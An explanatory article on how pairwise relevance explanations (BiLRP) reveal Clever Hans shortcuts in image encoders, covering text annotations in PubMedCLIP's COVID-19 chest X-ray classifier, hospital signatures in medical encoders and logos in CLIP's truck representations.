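# Clever Hans strategies found by pairwise explanations of SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP image encoders

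## Encoders, similarity scores and explanations by pairs of image regions

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other models take as input. Someone with only a few hundred labelled pictures can download an encoder that a large laboratory trained on millions, leave it unchanged, and use the labelled pictures to train a simple model, called the downstream classifier, on its representations. Several popular encoders, including SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, learn without task labels such as "fish" or "fire engine".

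A good encoder gives similar representations to pictures of the same kind of thing. It can do so for a poor reason, such as a caption, a logo or a person that appears in both pictures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) reported such cases in several widely used encoders. Their main tool divides the similarity of two pictures among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

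### The horse and the watermark

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was actually responding to cues that its trainer unknowingly gave through body language.

In machine learning, a Clever Hans strategy is a way of reaching the correct output through features that have no proper bearing on the task. In a much-cited example, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older, non-neural image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Its test accuracy was excellent. But about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner, and a heatmap of the pixels behind the classifier's output centred on that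 watermark. Cutting the watermark out of horse pictures greatly weakened the output for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained on the same photographs hardly reacted when the watermark was removed.

This was not the first use of the idea. The same group had already described the tag in 2016, and Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, used "horse" for music-recognition software that appears to solve a problem without solving it, a usage that goes back to 2014. The watermark case is still the better model for what follows, because the heatmap raised a suspicion and a separate step, the cutting and pasting, tested it. Test accuracy could not have raised or tested that suspicion, since the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

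### What each encoder's training rewards

With a labelled dataset, the fault is easy to locate because the tag occurred with the label "horse". An encoder that learns without labels is instead trained on a substitute task chosen by its designers, and that task determines which features are useful to represent.

For SimCLR the substitute task is to match two crops of one picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take a batch of unlabelled pictures and make two altered copies of each, by cropping at random, scaling the crop back to full size, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder turns each copy into a representation. A small extra network, which the designers throw away after training, turns the representation into a vector $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same picture the training loss is

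$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how heavily the nearest rivals count. The loss falls as $z_i$ moves towards its partner and away from every other copy in the batch. With 4,096 pictures in a batch, there are 8,190 of those others.

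This formula rewards any feature that two crops of a picture share and that most other pictures lack, whether or not the feature has to do with objects. Different crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a histogram of colours is enough to tell which crops belong together. Chen and colleagues conjectured that a network trained on crops alone would exploit this. In their experiments with one alteration at a time, the network could match the pairs almost perfectly and still produce a poor representation. They therefore distorted the colours of the crops as well. Raising the strength of the distortion from an eighth to full increased the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's representations from 59.6% to 63.2%. Supervised training, which does not involve matching crops, did not need the stronger distortion, and the same change lowered an ordinary supervised network's accuracy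 from 77.0% to 75.7%. Colour distortion blocks only this shortcut, so the network can still use other features that survive cropping.

Barlow Twins keeps the two altered copies and drops the comparison with other pictures. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, measure across a batch how strongly output $i$ for the first copies correlates with output $j$ for the second copies, call that correlation $C_{ij}$, and minimise

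$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first sum pushes each output for one crop to rise and fall with the same output for the other crop. The second pushes different outputs to carry different information, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. In shortened training runs, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with the first sum alone and 0.1% with the second alone. Barlow Twins still rewards much the same features as SimCLR, those that are present in both crops and vary from picture to picture.

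CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for pictures and one for text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own text and lowers it for all mismatched pairs. Random cropping is the only alteration to the pictures. Training favours anything in a picture that helps to identify its caption. Printed words are an obvious candidate, since a brand name on the side of a van may well appear in the text beside the photograph. Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills that CLIP learned during training. PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, is CLIP trained further on radiology pictures and their captions.

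Whether reading text in images is a fault depends on the task. It helps someone search a photo archive by shop name, but it becomes a Clever Hans strategy when the task is to recognise a disease or a type of truck. An encoder's designers cannot decide in advance whether it is a fault, because they do not know the task.

The word "unsupervised" is also used loosely. Kauffmann and colleagues apply it to all these encoders, including CLIP, although captions are a form of guidance. Radford and colleagues note that earlier researchers had described much the same kind of training as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. All these encoders are trained without labels for the eventual task.

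Researchers usually evaluate such encoders by freezing them and training a linear classifier on ImageNet. Zbontar and colleagues report accuracies of 69.3% for SimCLR and 73.2% for Barlow Twins, against 76.5% for a supervised network with the same standard ResNet-50 architecture. These accuracies don't show which image features the predictions depend on.

### The similarity score

To find out, one first needs a quantity to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues use the dot product of two pictures' representations. If $\Phi(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$, and $\Phi_m(x)$ its $m$-th number, the similarity score is

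$$y(x, x') = \sum_m \Phi_m(x)\,\Phi_m(x') .$$

Two pictures score high when their large numbers fall in the same positions.

This score differs a little from what the training objectives measure. SimCLR and CLIP compare vectors after scaling them to length one, and both SimCLR and Barlow Twins apply their loss to the output of the extra network that the user never sees. The dot product has no fixed upper limit, because doubling every number in one representation doubles the score. A score of 10 therefore means little by itself. It becomes informative when compared with other scores from the same encoder and when divided among pairs of image regions.

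### From LRP to BiLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides one output of a network among the pixels of one picture. It starts at the output, whose whole value counts as "relevance", and works backwards a layer at a time. Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Write $z_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the layer above, usually the activation of $j$ times the weight of the connection. Then neuron $j$ receives

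$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}}\, R_k .$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1, so they receive 4 and 2. Repeating this step down to the input gives every pixel a share, and a heatmap can show these shares. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to find the watermark.

A similarity score depends on two pictures at once. It comes from multiplying their representations, so an explanation that credits single features is not enough. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for text, and it holds equally for images. A heatmap on the first picture could mark a caption and a truck without showing what either of them matched in the second. The first caption also contributes nothing to the score alone, because the product drops to zero if the caption in the second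 picture is removed.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP to supply a pairwise, or second-order, explanation, one that credits pairs of features jointly. In principle it passes relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons below. Doing this directly would be hopeless for a large network, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Eberle and colleagues proved that the computation splits into ordinary LRP runs:

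$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_m, x') .$$

For each dimension $m$ of the representation, the method uses LRP to trace the dimension back to the pixels of each picture, which gives one map per picture. It then forms the outer product of the two maps, a table with a row for every pixel of the first picture and a column for every pixel of the second. Each entry is the product of the two pixels' shares. Finally, the method adds up the tables for all dimensions.

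For example, pictures A and B each have a text region and an object region, and the encoder represents both pictures as (3, 1). Their similarity score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Dimension 1 comes entirely from the text, and dimension 2 from the object. For dimension 1, each picture's LRP map has 3 on the text and 0 on the object, so the outer product of the two maps assigns 9 to the text–text pair and 0 to every other pair. Dimension 2 adds 1 to the object–object pair.

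| | Text in B | Object in B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A | 9 | 0 |
| Object in A | 0 | 1 |

The encoder correctly gives the two pictures a high score, since they show the same object, but nine tenths of that score comes from the text. A picture with the same text and no object, represented as (3, 0), scores 9 against A, while one with the object and no text, (0, 1), scores 1. Ranking pictures by their similarity to A would therefore wrongly place the picture without the object above the one with it.

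Real dimensions seldom separate the text from the object so cleanly. If dimension 1 instead draws 2 of its 3 units from the text and 1 from the object in both pictures, the representations and the score stay the same, but BiLRP now gives 4 to the text–text pair, 2 to each of the two mixed pairs and 2 to the object–object pair. The explanation changes only because the network computed the same numbers differently. BiLRP relies on LRP maps to trace that computation, so its explanation can be no better than those maps.

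In both versions the entries add up to 10. Eberle and colleagues call this property conservation and prove it for rectifier networks with zero biases. Each neuron in a rectifier network outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A bias is a constant added to the sum. If each LRP map sums to the value of its dimension, the outer product for dimension $m$ sums to $\Phi_m(x)\,\Phi_m(x')$, and adding over the dimensions gives the dot product. With nonzero biases, conservation fails because the biases take a share of the relevance, which is then not assigned to any pixel. If the two neurons above had contributed 2 and 1 and a bias had contributed 3, half of the relevance would have gone to the bias.

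The encoders in the study do not strictly meet the condition. A ResNet-50 contains normalisation layers that add constants, and CLIP's version ends in an attention layer, which is not a rectifier layer. Conservation in such networks takes extra care, and *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) addresses propagation rules for the ResNet family. Kauffmann and colleagues ran BiLRP with the default settings of Zennit, an LRP software package that handles ResNet-50. The pair scores for these encoders are best read as relative weights, because they are not guaranteed to sum exactly to the similarity score.

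Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the researchers sum the scores within small patches and leave out pairs with scores close to zero. The published figures show the two pictures with lines between the patches that contributed most to the similarity score.

Eberle and colleagues tested the accuracy of BiLRP's explanations on a task where the right answer was known. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences until it made almost no errors, then compared several methods' explanations with the true matches. BiLRP's explanations were the closest, and it worked best with a setting that gave somewhat more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones. This is good evidence that BiLRP works for a small network on an artificial task, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a ResNet-50.

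Eberle and colleagues also applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, and found oddities. Part of the similarity between successive video frames of a footballer came from the corner flag behind the player, and they compared this to Clever Hans. VGG-16 had learned from labels, however, while Kauffmann and colleagues claim novelty for encoders and detectors trained without them.

The cases in Kauffmann and colleagues all compare pictures with pictures. Later work applies pairwise explanation to the similarity between a picture and a text, which is what CLIP's training compares. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses a method from game theory to attribute this similarity to combinations of image patches and words. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) converts existing single-feature heatmaps for CLIP and related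 models into pairwise ones, recovering links between words and image patches that the originals miss.

### How a fault can reach a classifier, and how it can stop short

Suppose an encoder's similarities do rest mostly on text. Does a classifier on top of it suffer? The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, gives a clear view of the question. Its output is linear in the representation, $f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x) + b$, and its weight vector $w$ is a sum of the training pictures' representations, each multiplied by a number $a_i$. Substituting one into the other gives

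$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i) + b ,$$

where $k(x, x_i)$ is the similarity score between the new picture and training picture $x_i$. The numbers $a_i$ are positive for training pictures of the positive class, negative for those of the other class, and zero for pictures that do not affect the boundary. A positive output means the positive class. The classifier is a weighted sum of the very scores that BiLRP explains.

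Suppose we train a classifier on the toy encoder's outputs for one positive picture with text and object, (3, 1), and one negative picture with neither, (0, 0). The margin is widest when $a$ = 0.2 for the positive picture, $a$ = −0.2 for the negative one, and $b$ = −1. A new picture with text and no object, (3, 0), has a similarity of 9 to the positive example, so the output is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8, and the classifier assigns it to the positive class. A picture with the object and no text, (0, 1), gets 0.2 × 1 − 1 = −0.8, so the classifier assigns it to the negative class. Both answers are wrong because the encoder's stronger response to text carries over to the classifier.

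If the negative training picture carries the same text, its representation is (3, 0) and the solution becomes $a$ = 2 and −2, again with $b$ = −1. The weight on the text dimension is now 2 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 0. A picture with the object alone gets 2 × 1 − 2 × 0 − 1 = 1, and a picture with the text alone gets −1, so both are classified correctly. The encoder has not changed, and text still supplies nine tenths of the similarity between two positive pictures, but the classifier cancels its contribution. This holds generally because the $a_i$ sum to zero in the standard support vector machine, so any feature with the same value in every training picture drops out.

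Cancelling requires a larger weight, and training normally penalises large weights. The second classifier puts a weight of 2 on the object dimension, where the first put 0.2. When an encoder represents the proper feature only faintly, this penalty makes the classifier less likely to use it. Kauffmann and colleagues make the related argument that if an encoder suppresses the features that matter, even a mild accidental correlation in the training data can determine what a classifier relies on.

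The fault therefore harms a downstream classifier only when the encoder gives prominence to the wrong feature and that feature correlates with the label in the classifier's training data. Many classifiers can then inherit the same weakness. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a plain-language account from the authors' research institute in Berlin, calls such encoders "a single point of failure". That is a fair description of the risk, but one still has to check whether a particular classifier has the weakness.

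### The design of the study

The study by Kauffmann and colleagues covers three classification tasks that use encoders (COVID-19 in chest X-rays, eight kinds of truck, sixteen kinds of fish) and one task for anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of flawless products and score how unusual each new picture is. The preprint appeared in August 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in March 2025. The study's figures in the following sections come from the preprint.

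For the encoders, the researchers first apply BiLRP to pairs of pictures. They then make a t-SNE map, which places every picture as a point on a plane so that pictures with similar representations land near one another, and colour the points by the suspect feature, such as whether a picture contains a logo. Separate clusters mean that the feature is prominent across the dataset. As Kauffmann and colleagues note, somebody must already have identified the feature to colour the points by it, so the map can support a suspicion from BiLRP but would not easily have led to it.

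The researchers next apply LRP to the downstream classifier to see whether its output depends on the same regions. They then measure performance on data in which the suspect feature no longer predicts the class. In two of the four tasks, they also remove the feature from the model or filter it out of the input, and measure performance again.

| Task | Pairwise explanation | Colours in the t-SNE map | Changed test conditions | Removal |
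|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | BiLRP | Data source and diagnosis | Results split by data source | None |
| Trucks | BiLRP | Presence of a logo | Logo added to every picture | CLIP only: internal features that respond to text |
| Fish | BiLRP | Presence of a person | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | None |
| Factory products | None; LRP on the anomaly score | No map | Different resizing method | Blur applied to every input |

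Adding a logo to every picture is a stronger check than splitting X-ray results by source, because it changes only one thing, much like adding the watermark to the Ferrari, while the two X-ray collections may differ in many ways. Only the X-ray classifier is a support vector machine. The truck and fish classifiers are linear models with a softmax output, which turns one score per class into probabilities. They too can give a feature zero weight if it does not help to tell the classes apart.

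The truck and fish experiments include a supervised baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. If it still performs well where an encoder trained without labels fails, the test images are unlikely to be the cause. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because all the truck and fish classes are ImageNet classes and the network has already been trained to distinguish them.

The choice of picture pairs calls for the most caution. Kauffmann and colleagues show a handful of BiLRP explanations, with pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, garbage trucks and fish in the main text and further examples in the supplement. They describe these as exemplary or as a selection and give no rates, so a reader cannot tell in what share of truck pairs a logo dominates CLIP's similarity score, or how the explanations would look for randomly drawn pairs. Explanations can in principle be summarised across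 a whole dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically clustered the heatmaps for all the horse pictures in their dataset and found four recurring strategies, two of them based on the source tag. For the encoders, the evidence beyond chosen examples comes from t-SNE maps, LRP maps averaged over whole groups of X-rays, and accuracy figures.

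## Written marks on chest X-rays and PubMedCLIP

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups wanted to train a program to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, but few had enough scans of COVID-19 patients. A common workaround was to take positive scans from a small new collection and negative ones from a large older archive. Kauffmann and colleagues recreated this setup with PubMedCLIP as the encoder.

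### The encoder and the merged scans

*Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (2021) presents PubMedCLIP, an image encoder for systems that answer questions about medical images. It improved earlier systems of that kind by up to 3%. Its radiology images came from ROCO, a collection of journal figures with captions averaging about 20 words. ROCO covers many body regions and several types of imaging, so PubMedCLIP does not specialize in chest X-rays. Figures in medical articles often contain arrows and letters that the caption explains, so detecting these marks can help an encoder match images to captions, as CLIP's training requires.

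Most of the negative scans come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A single hospital took these scans between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed, so all of them are negative. The positive scans come from a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) describes this collection as hand-picked from figures in publications and gathered from medical websites, with patients from 26 countries. It also contains scans of people without COVID-19, which turn out to be the important ones.

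| Source | Training positives | Training negatives | Test positives | Test negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 272 | 168 | 70 | 25 |
| NIH | 0 | 2,552 | 0 | 45 |

Kauffmann and colleagues kept all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. In the training set, a scan's source closely matches its diagnosis. Labeling only the GitHub scans positive, without examining the lungs, would correctly classify 2,824 of the 2,992 training scans, or 94%.

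The researchers weighted the classes when training the support vector machine to make up for the shortage of positive scans. In the usual form of such weighting, each positive scan would count ten times as much as each negative one.

### What the explanations showed

For pairs of COVID-positive scans, BiLRP traced the similarity score to text-like annotations on both images. The main text shows two such pairs. The supplement adds pairs from the other groups, each pair sharing a diagnosis and source, and BiLRP again links the annotations. These are very similar in type and position on the NIH scans but vary on the GitHub scans.

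In the t-SNE map of PubMedCLIP's representations, the clusters follow the source of the scans more closely than the diagnosis. The positive scans gather in a few places but overlap heavily with the negative scans from GitHub. The map supports a broader and vaguer claim than BiLRP does, because its colours do not mark which scans carry text. The clusters would look the same if the encoder had picked up the contrast or cropping rather than the text.

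Kauffmann and colleagues then ran LRP on the classifier itself, both for selected scans that it had classified correctly and averaged over each whole group. Annotations stood out again, most strongly as evidence for "positive" on the COVID-19 scans. Marks in the upper right corner counted towards "negative".

The researchers use this to explain the classifier's errors. NIH scans make up 94% of the negatives in training, so the classifier learns to treat their corner mark as a sign of not having COVID-19. Negative scans from GitHub have their marks elsewhere, so they lack this sign and the classifier often labels them positive.

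### Ten false positives among 25 scans

The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on the test set and 75.2% on the GitHub scans alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly. The false positive rate was 14% overall, 40% on GitHub scans and 0% on NIH scans.

A false positive rate of 14% on all 70 negatives and one of 40% on the 25 GitHub negatives both amount to about 10 scans, so every false positive came from GitHub. The rates also imply that the classifier detected about 64 of the 70 positives, which all came from GitHub too. The classifier and the positive scans are the same in both evaluations, so the fall from 88.6% to 75.2% comes entirely from leaving out 45 NIH scans that the classifier had correctly labeled negative.

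The false positive rate of 10 out of 25 comes from a small sample. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 59%, and should probably be wider because the collection often holds several scans of one patient, which are not independent. The difference between the sources is much more certain than the rate. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 70 negatives, the chance of all ten landing on GitHub scans would have been about 1 in 120,000.

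The overall figure also depends heavily on the mixture the researchers chose for the test set. If they had kept the proportions of the training negatives, the 25 GitHub negatives would have come with about 380 from NIH. With the same ten errors, and none among the added scans, the false positive rate would have been 2.5% and the balanced accuracy about 94%. A developer who held out a random fifth of the merged data would have seen similar results and had little reason to investigate further.

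The classifier does more than tell the sources apart. The rule that calls every GitHub scan positive gets 82% balanced accuracy on this test set but only 50% on the GitHub part, since it misclassifies all 25 negatives there. The classifier gets about 15 of them right, so it must use something that differs between positive and negative scans within the GitHub collection. That could be lung disease or another difference related to where the scans came from.

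Such accidental links are easy to find in the tables that Cohen and colleagues give for September 2020. One of the 42 patients from Australia and New Zealand had COVID-19, compared with 91 of the 123 from southern Europe. 84% of the frontal images of patients lying on their backs showed COVID-19, compared with 59% of those in the standard upright view from behind. Kauffmann and colleagues split their data by patient, not by hospital or publication, so links of this kind could help the classifier on the test scans as well, and even the 75.2% may overstate its performance.

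Kauffmann and colleagues argue that a 40% false positive rate on the GitHub scans rules out any practical use, which is fair. They also argue that these scans are closer to real-world conditions because they are more varied. But Cohen and colleagues warn that people tend to publish images because they are clear or interesting, so the collection does not represent the cases a hospital would see. The 40% rate is still good evidence of a fault, though it is a poor estimate of how often a working system would raise a false alarm.

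### Text, illness and other differences between the sources

Kauffmann and colleagues write that PubMedCLIP's reliance on text explains the high false positive rate "a posteriori". The preprint reports the error rates before introducing BiLRP, so the analysis did not predict them. But BiLRP needed neither the source of the scans nor a classifier, and anyone who had run it beforehand would have had reason to worry about annotations. They would still not have known that a quarter or a half of some group would be misclassified, or which group.

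The evidence for the role of text has some gaps. The errors are GitHub negatives that the classifier mistook for GitHub positives. Because a support vector machine's output is a weighted sum of similarity scores, explaining these errors requires pairs of one GitHub negative and one GitHub positive, but the two images in each published pair have the same diagnosis. The preprint also reports no test in which the researchers masked the annotations and reran the classifier.

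Such a test would have been informative because the preprint gives two explanations for the errors, and they predict different results. According to the main text, the classifier's reliance on text makes GitHub's positive and negative scans hard to separate. If annotations on the negatives push the output towards "positive", masking them should remove many of the ten errors. According to the supplement, the problem is that GitHub negatives lack the NIH corner mark. In that case, masking their annotations would change little, but pasting the NIH mark into the upper right corner should correct many of the errors. Both explanations could be partly true, and LRP maps alone don't show how much each contributes.

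There is also a medical explanation. The NIH archive records 14 kinds of finding and nobody assembled it around pneumonia. The GitHub collection is largely about pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues count 679 frontal images, of which 468 show COVID-19. Another 178 show some other pneumonia:

| Cause of pneumonia other than COVID-19 | Frontal images |
|---|---|
| Bacteria, such as *Streptococcus* and *Klebsiella* | 46 |
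| Other viruses, including SARS (16), MERS (10) and influenza (4) | 38 |
| Fungi, nearly all *Pneumocystis* | 26 |
| Inhaled or fatty material | 9 |
| Unknown | 59 |

At least 84% of the images without COVID-19 show a different pneumonia. Kauffmann and colleagues used a somewhat different selection, with 342 positives and 193 negatives, but if the mixture was similar, about 21 of their 25 GitHub test negatives came from patients with another lung infection or inflammation. A careful human reader might also confuse these scans with COVID-19. Cohen and colleagues summarise guidance from several radiology societies that abnormal findings on a chest image are not specific to COVID-19.

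They also measured how hard it is to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. They trained simple classifiers on representations from a network that had learned from seven large chest X-ray collections, then tested them on scans from a continent missing from the training data. The best classifier got an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure is rough because the experiment had only 27 scans of other pneumonias, and moving to another continent makes the task harder. Even so, a classifier on an encoder that ignored text completely could have produced many false positives among the GitHub scans and none among the NIH ones.

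The class weighting pushes in the same direction. If each positive counts ten times, the 272 GitHub positives carry about 16 times the weight of the 168 GitHub negatives. Where the encoder represents the two kinds of scan similarly, training will favour "positive".

Finally, the two sources differ in ways that neither a doctor nor someone reading the captions would notice. Cohen and colleagues note that they could not control what happened to an image between the hospital's archive and the published PDF or web page. Resizing, compression and contrast changes can all leave traces.

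The LRP maps make it likely that annotations contribute to the ten errors, but how many they account for is unknown. Illness is a serious alternative explanation for the rest.

### The same sources tested on outside hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had already studied nearly the same combination of data, and done more of the checks, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They took negatives from the NIH archive and positives from the GitHub collection, as the developers of several well-known COVID-19 detectors had done, and trained whole networks with labels. They left out the GitHub negatives, so every positive came from GitHub and every negative from the NIH. In an account by the Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington, Janizek calls this "worst-case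 confounding", because a network can succeed by recognising the dataset without learning anything about the disease.

The team therefore also tested on scans from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a fuller version of the study, reports an AUC of 0.992 on held-out scans from the original sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones, a loss of about half the advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed a similar gap.

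One of the additional models closely resembles the PubMedCLIP setup. DeGrave and colleagues froze a network trained on ImageNet labels and fitted a logistic regression to its 1,024-number representations of the X-rays. The gap was no smaller. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that faults of this kind generally come less from the data than from how encoders learn without labels, but they have no supervised baseline in the X-ray task. Their argument is hard to maintain for these X-rays, because networks trained with labels failed on much the same data. Merging the two sources is therefore enough to cause the problem, regardless of how much PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text adds to it.

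DeGrave and colleagues also changed the images, a step missing from the PubMedCLIP case. Their heatmaps had highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that radiographers place on a scan to mark the patient's left or right. When they swapped these letters between a positive and a negative scan, the output for the positive scan fell by 5.63 in log odds and the output for the negative scan rose by 13.85. In the thesis, the negative scan starts at −13.86 and ends at −0.01, so swapping the letter raised the network's odds for COVID-19 from about one in a million to roughly even. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. They then repeated the letter swap on a random sample of scans and confirmed the pattern.

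DeGrave and colleagues also cropped every scan to its central 75% to remove the text and retrained the networks, but performance at the outside hospitals did not improve. They think the scans contained many overlapping shortcuts, so a network without the letters could still use the size of the lungs in the frame, the position of the shoulder blades or the texture of the image. Moving the shoulders of one negative scan to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive scans, raised a network's output for that scan by 6.57 in log odds.

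Testing the existing PubMedCLIP classifier on X-rays with the text masked would measure how much it uses the text. Training a new classifier on the masked X-rays would show whether the text was the only obstacle, and the cropping experiment suggests that it was not.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered a slightly different form of the medical explanation. The GitHub positives come largely from publications and so probably show clear signs of disease, whereas some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. This check addresses positives that look healthy, but not negatives that look like COVID-19, which are the problem with the 25 GitHub scans.

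Testing at outside hospitals is imperfect too. The team's networks could also learn to identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays entered the body from the front or the back, with an AUC of about 0.95 or better even at new hospitals. In both of the team's datasets, a larger share of the men than of the women were positive, so a classifier that relied on sex would keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital and appear sounder than it was.

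Better data helped more than cropping. The researchers built a third dataset from positive and negative scans taken at the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the NIH and GitHub scans, while networks trained on about 20 times as many Spanish scans from less closely matched sources reached 0.70.

### Hospital and scanner signatures in newer encoders

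PubMedCLIP dates from 2021, and hospitals can now choose from many encoders trained on far more medical images. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that variety in the training data does not remove the marks of any one source.

*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) revives "Name That Dataset!", a game from 2011 in which a network identifies which collection a picture came from. The game exposed differences even between large, carefully curated public collections of chest X-rays. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier on encoders' representations of chest X-rays identified the scanner's maker, out of 15, with 86% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 47% accuracy. Uniform random guessing would be about 7% and 3% accurate, although always choosing the most common maker could do much better.

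The same study compared 153 pairs of models on 2,500 chest X-rays to find what determines how far two models agree about a given scan. On its own, the source dataset explained 48% of the variation in agreement, and the 14 medical findings explained 10%. These factors overlap, since some sources have sicker patients. Beyond what the other factors explained, the source accounted for 14% and the findings for less than 1%. So the clustering by source in PubMedCLIP's t-SNE map is not unique to that older encoder, and something other than text could cause it.

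Tests in pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, are more thorough. Pathology images differ between hospitals because of the stain and scanner they use, even without any lettering. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten encoders and found that all of them strongly represented the hospital. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the representations of all but one encoder.

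A classifier need not use that signature, but the 2025 study of ten encoders found that images of other cancers from the same hospital led the classifier to name the wrong type of cancer. Similarly, GitHub negatives may have been too close to GitHub positives. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes how stain and scanner can become shortcuts when one institution supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones.

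PathoROB, a public benchmark, measures how far encoders group images by biology rather than by hospital. Its robustness index runs from 0, where an image's nearest neighbours in the representation share its hospital, to 1, where they share its biology. Across 20 encoders, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher. According to BIFOLD, the benchmark's paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Dippel, Ruff and Müller worked on both PathoROB and the PubMedCLIP study, so the two are not fully independent.

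Correcting stain colours and adjusting the representations for each hospital reduced the problem in those tests but did not remove it. Retraining the encoder seems to go further. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training raised the robustness index of every encoder tested by 0.048 to 0.366 and brought most to around 0.9. The encoders' ability to group images by biological class changed comparatively little, so most of the hospital signature apparently did not help them tell tissues apart.

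## Logos on garbage trucks and CLIP

PubMedCLIP is derived from CLIP, so its response to annotations on X-rays suggests that CLIP may have a similar weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs of trucks by pasting a logo onto each one. With the logo added, the classifier built on CLIP lost 18 of its 340 correct answers, while the classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost one in total.

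### Eight kinds of truck

ImageNet has eight truck classes: minivan, moving van, police van, fire engine, garbage truck, pickup, tow truck and trailer truck. For each encoder, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell these classes apart and tested it on 400 pictures, 50 from each class.

For pairs of garbage truck pictures, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a text logo in the lower left corner of both pictures. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the score came from the garbage trucks. The logo finding therefore applies only to CLIP, not to encoders trained without labels in general.

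The difference fits the training tasks, since a mark in the corner will often fall outside at least one of the two crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins must match. Kauffmann and colleagues write that these encoders "presumably" suppress the logo because it is so far from the centre, but they report no test of this. The supervised baseline also matched truck with truck, but only roughly, without distinguishing parts such as the wheels and the roof.

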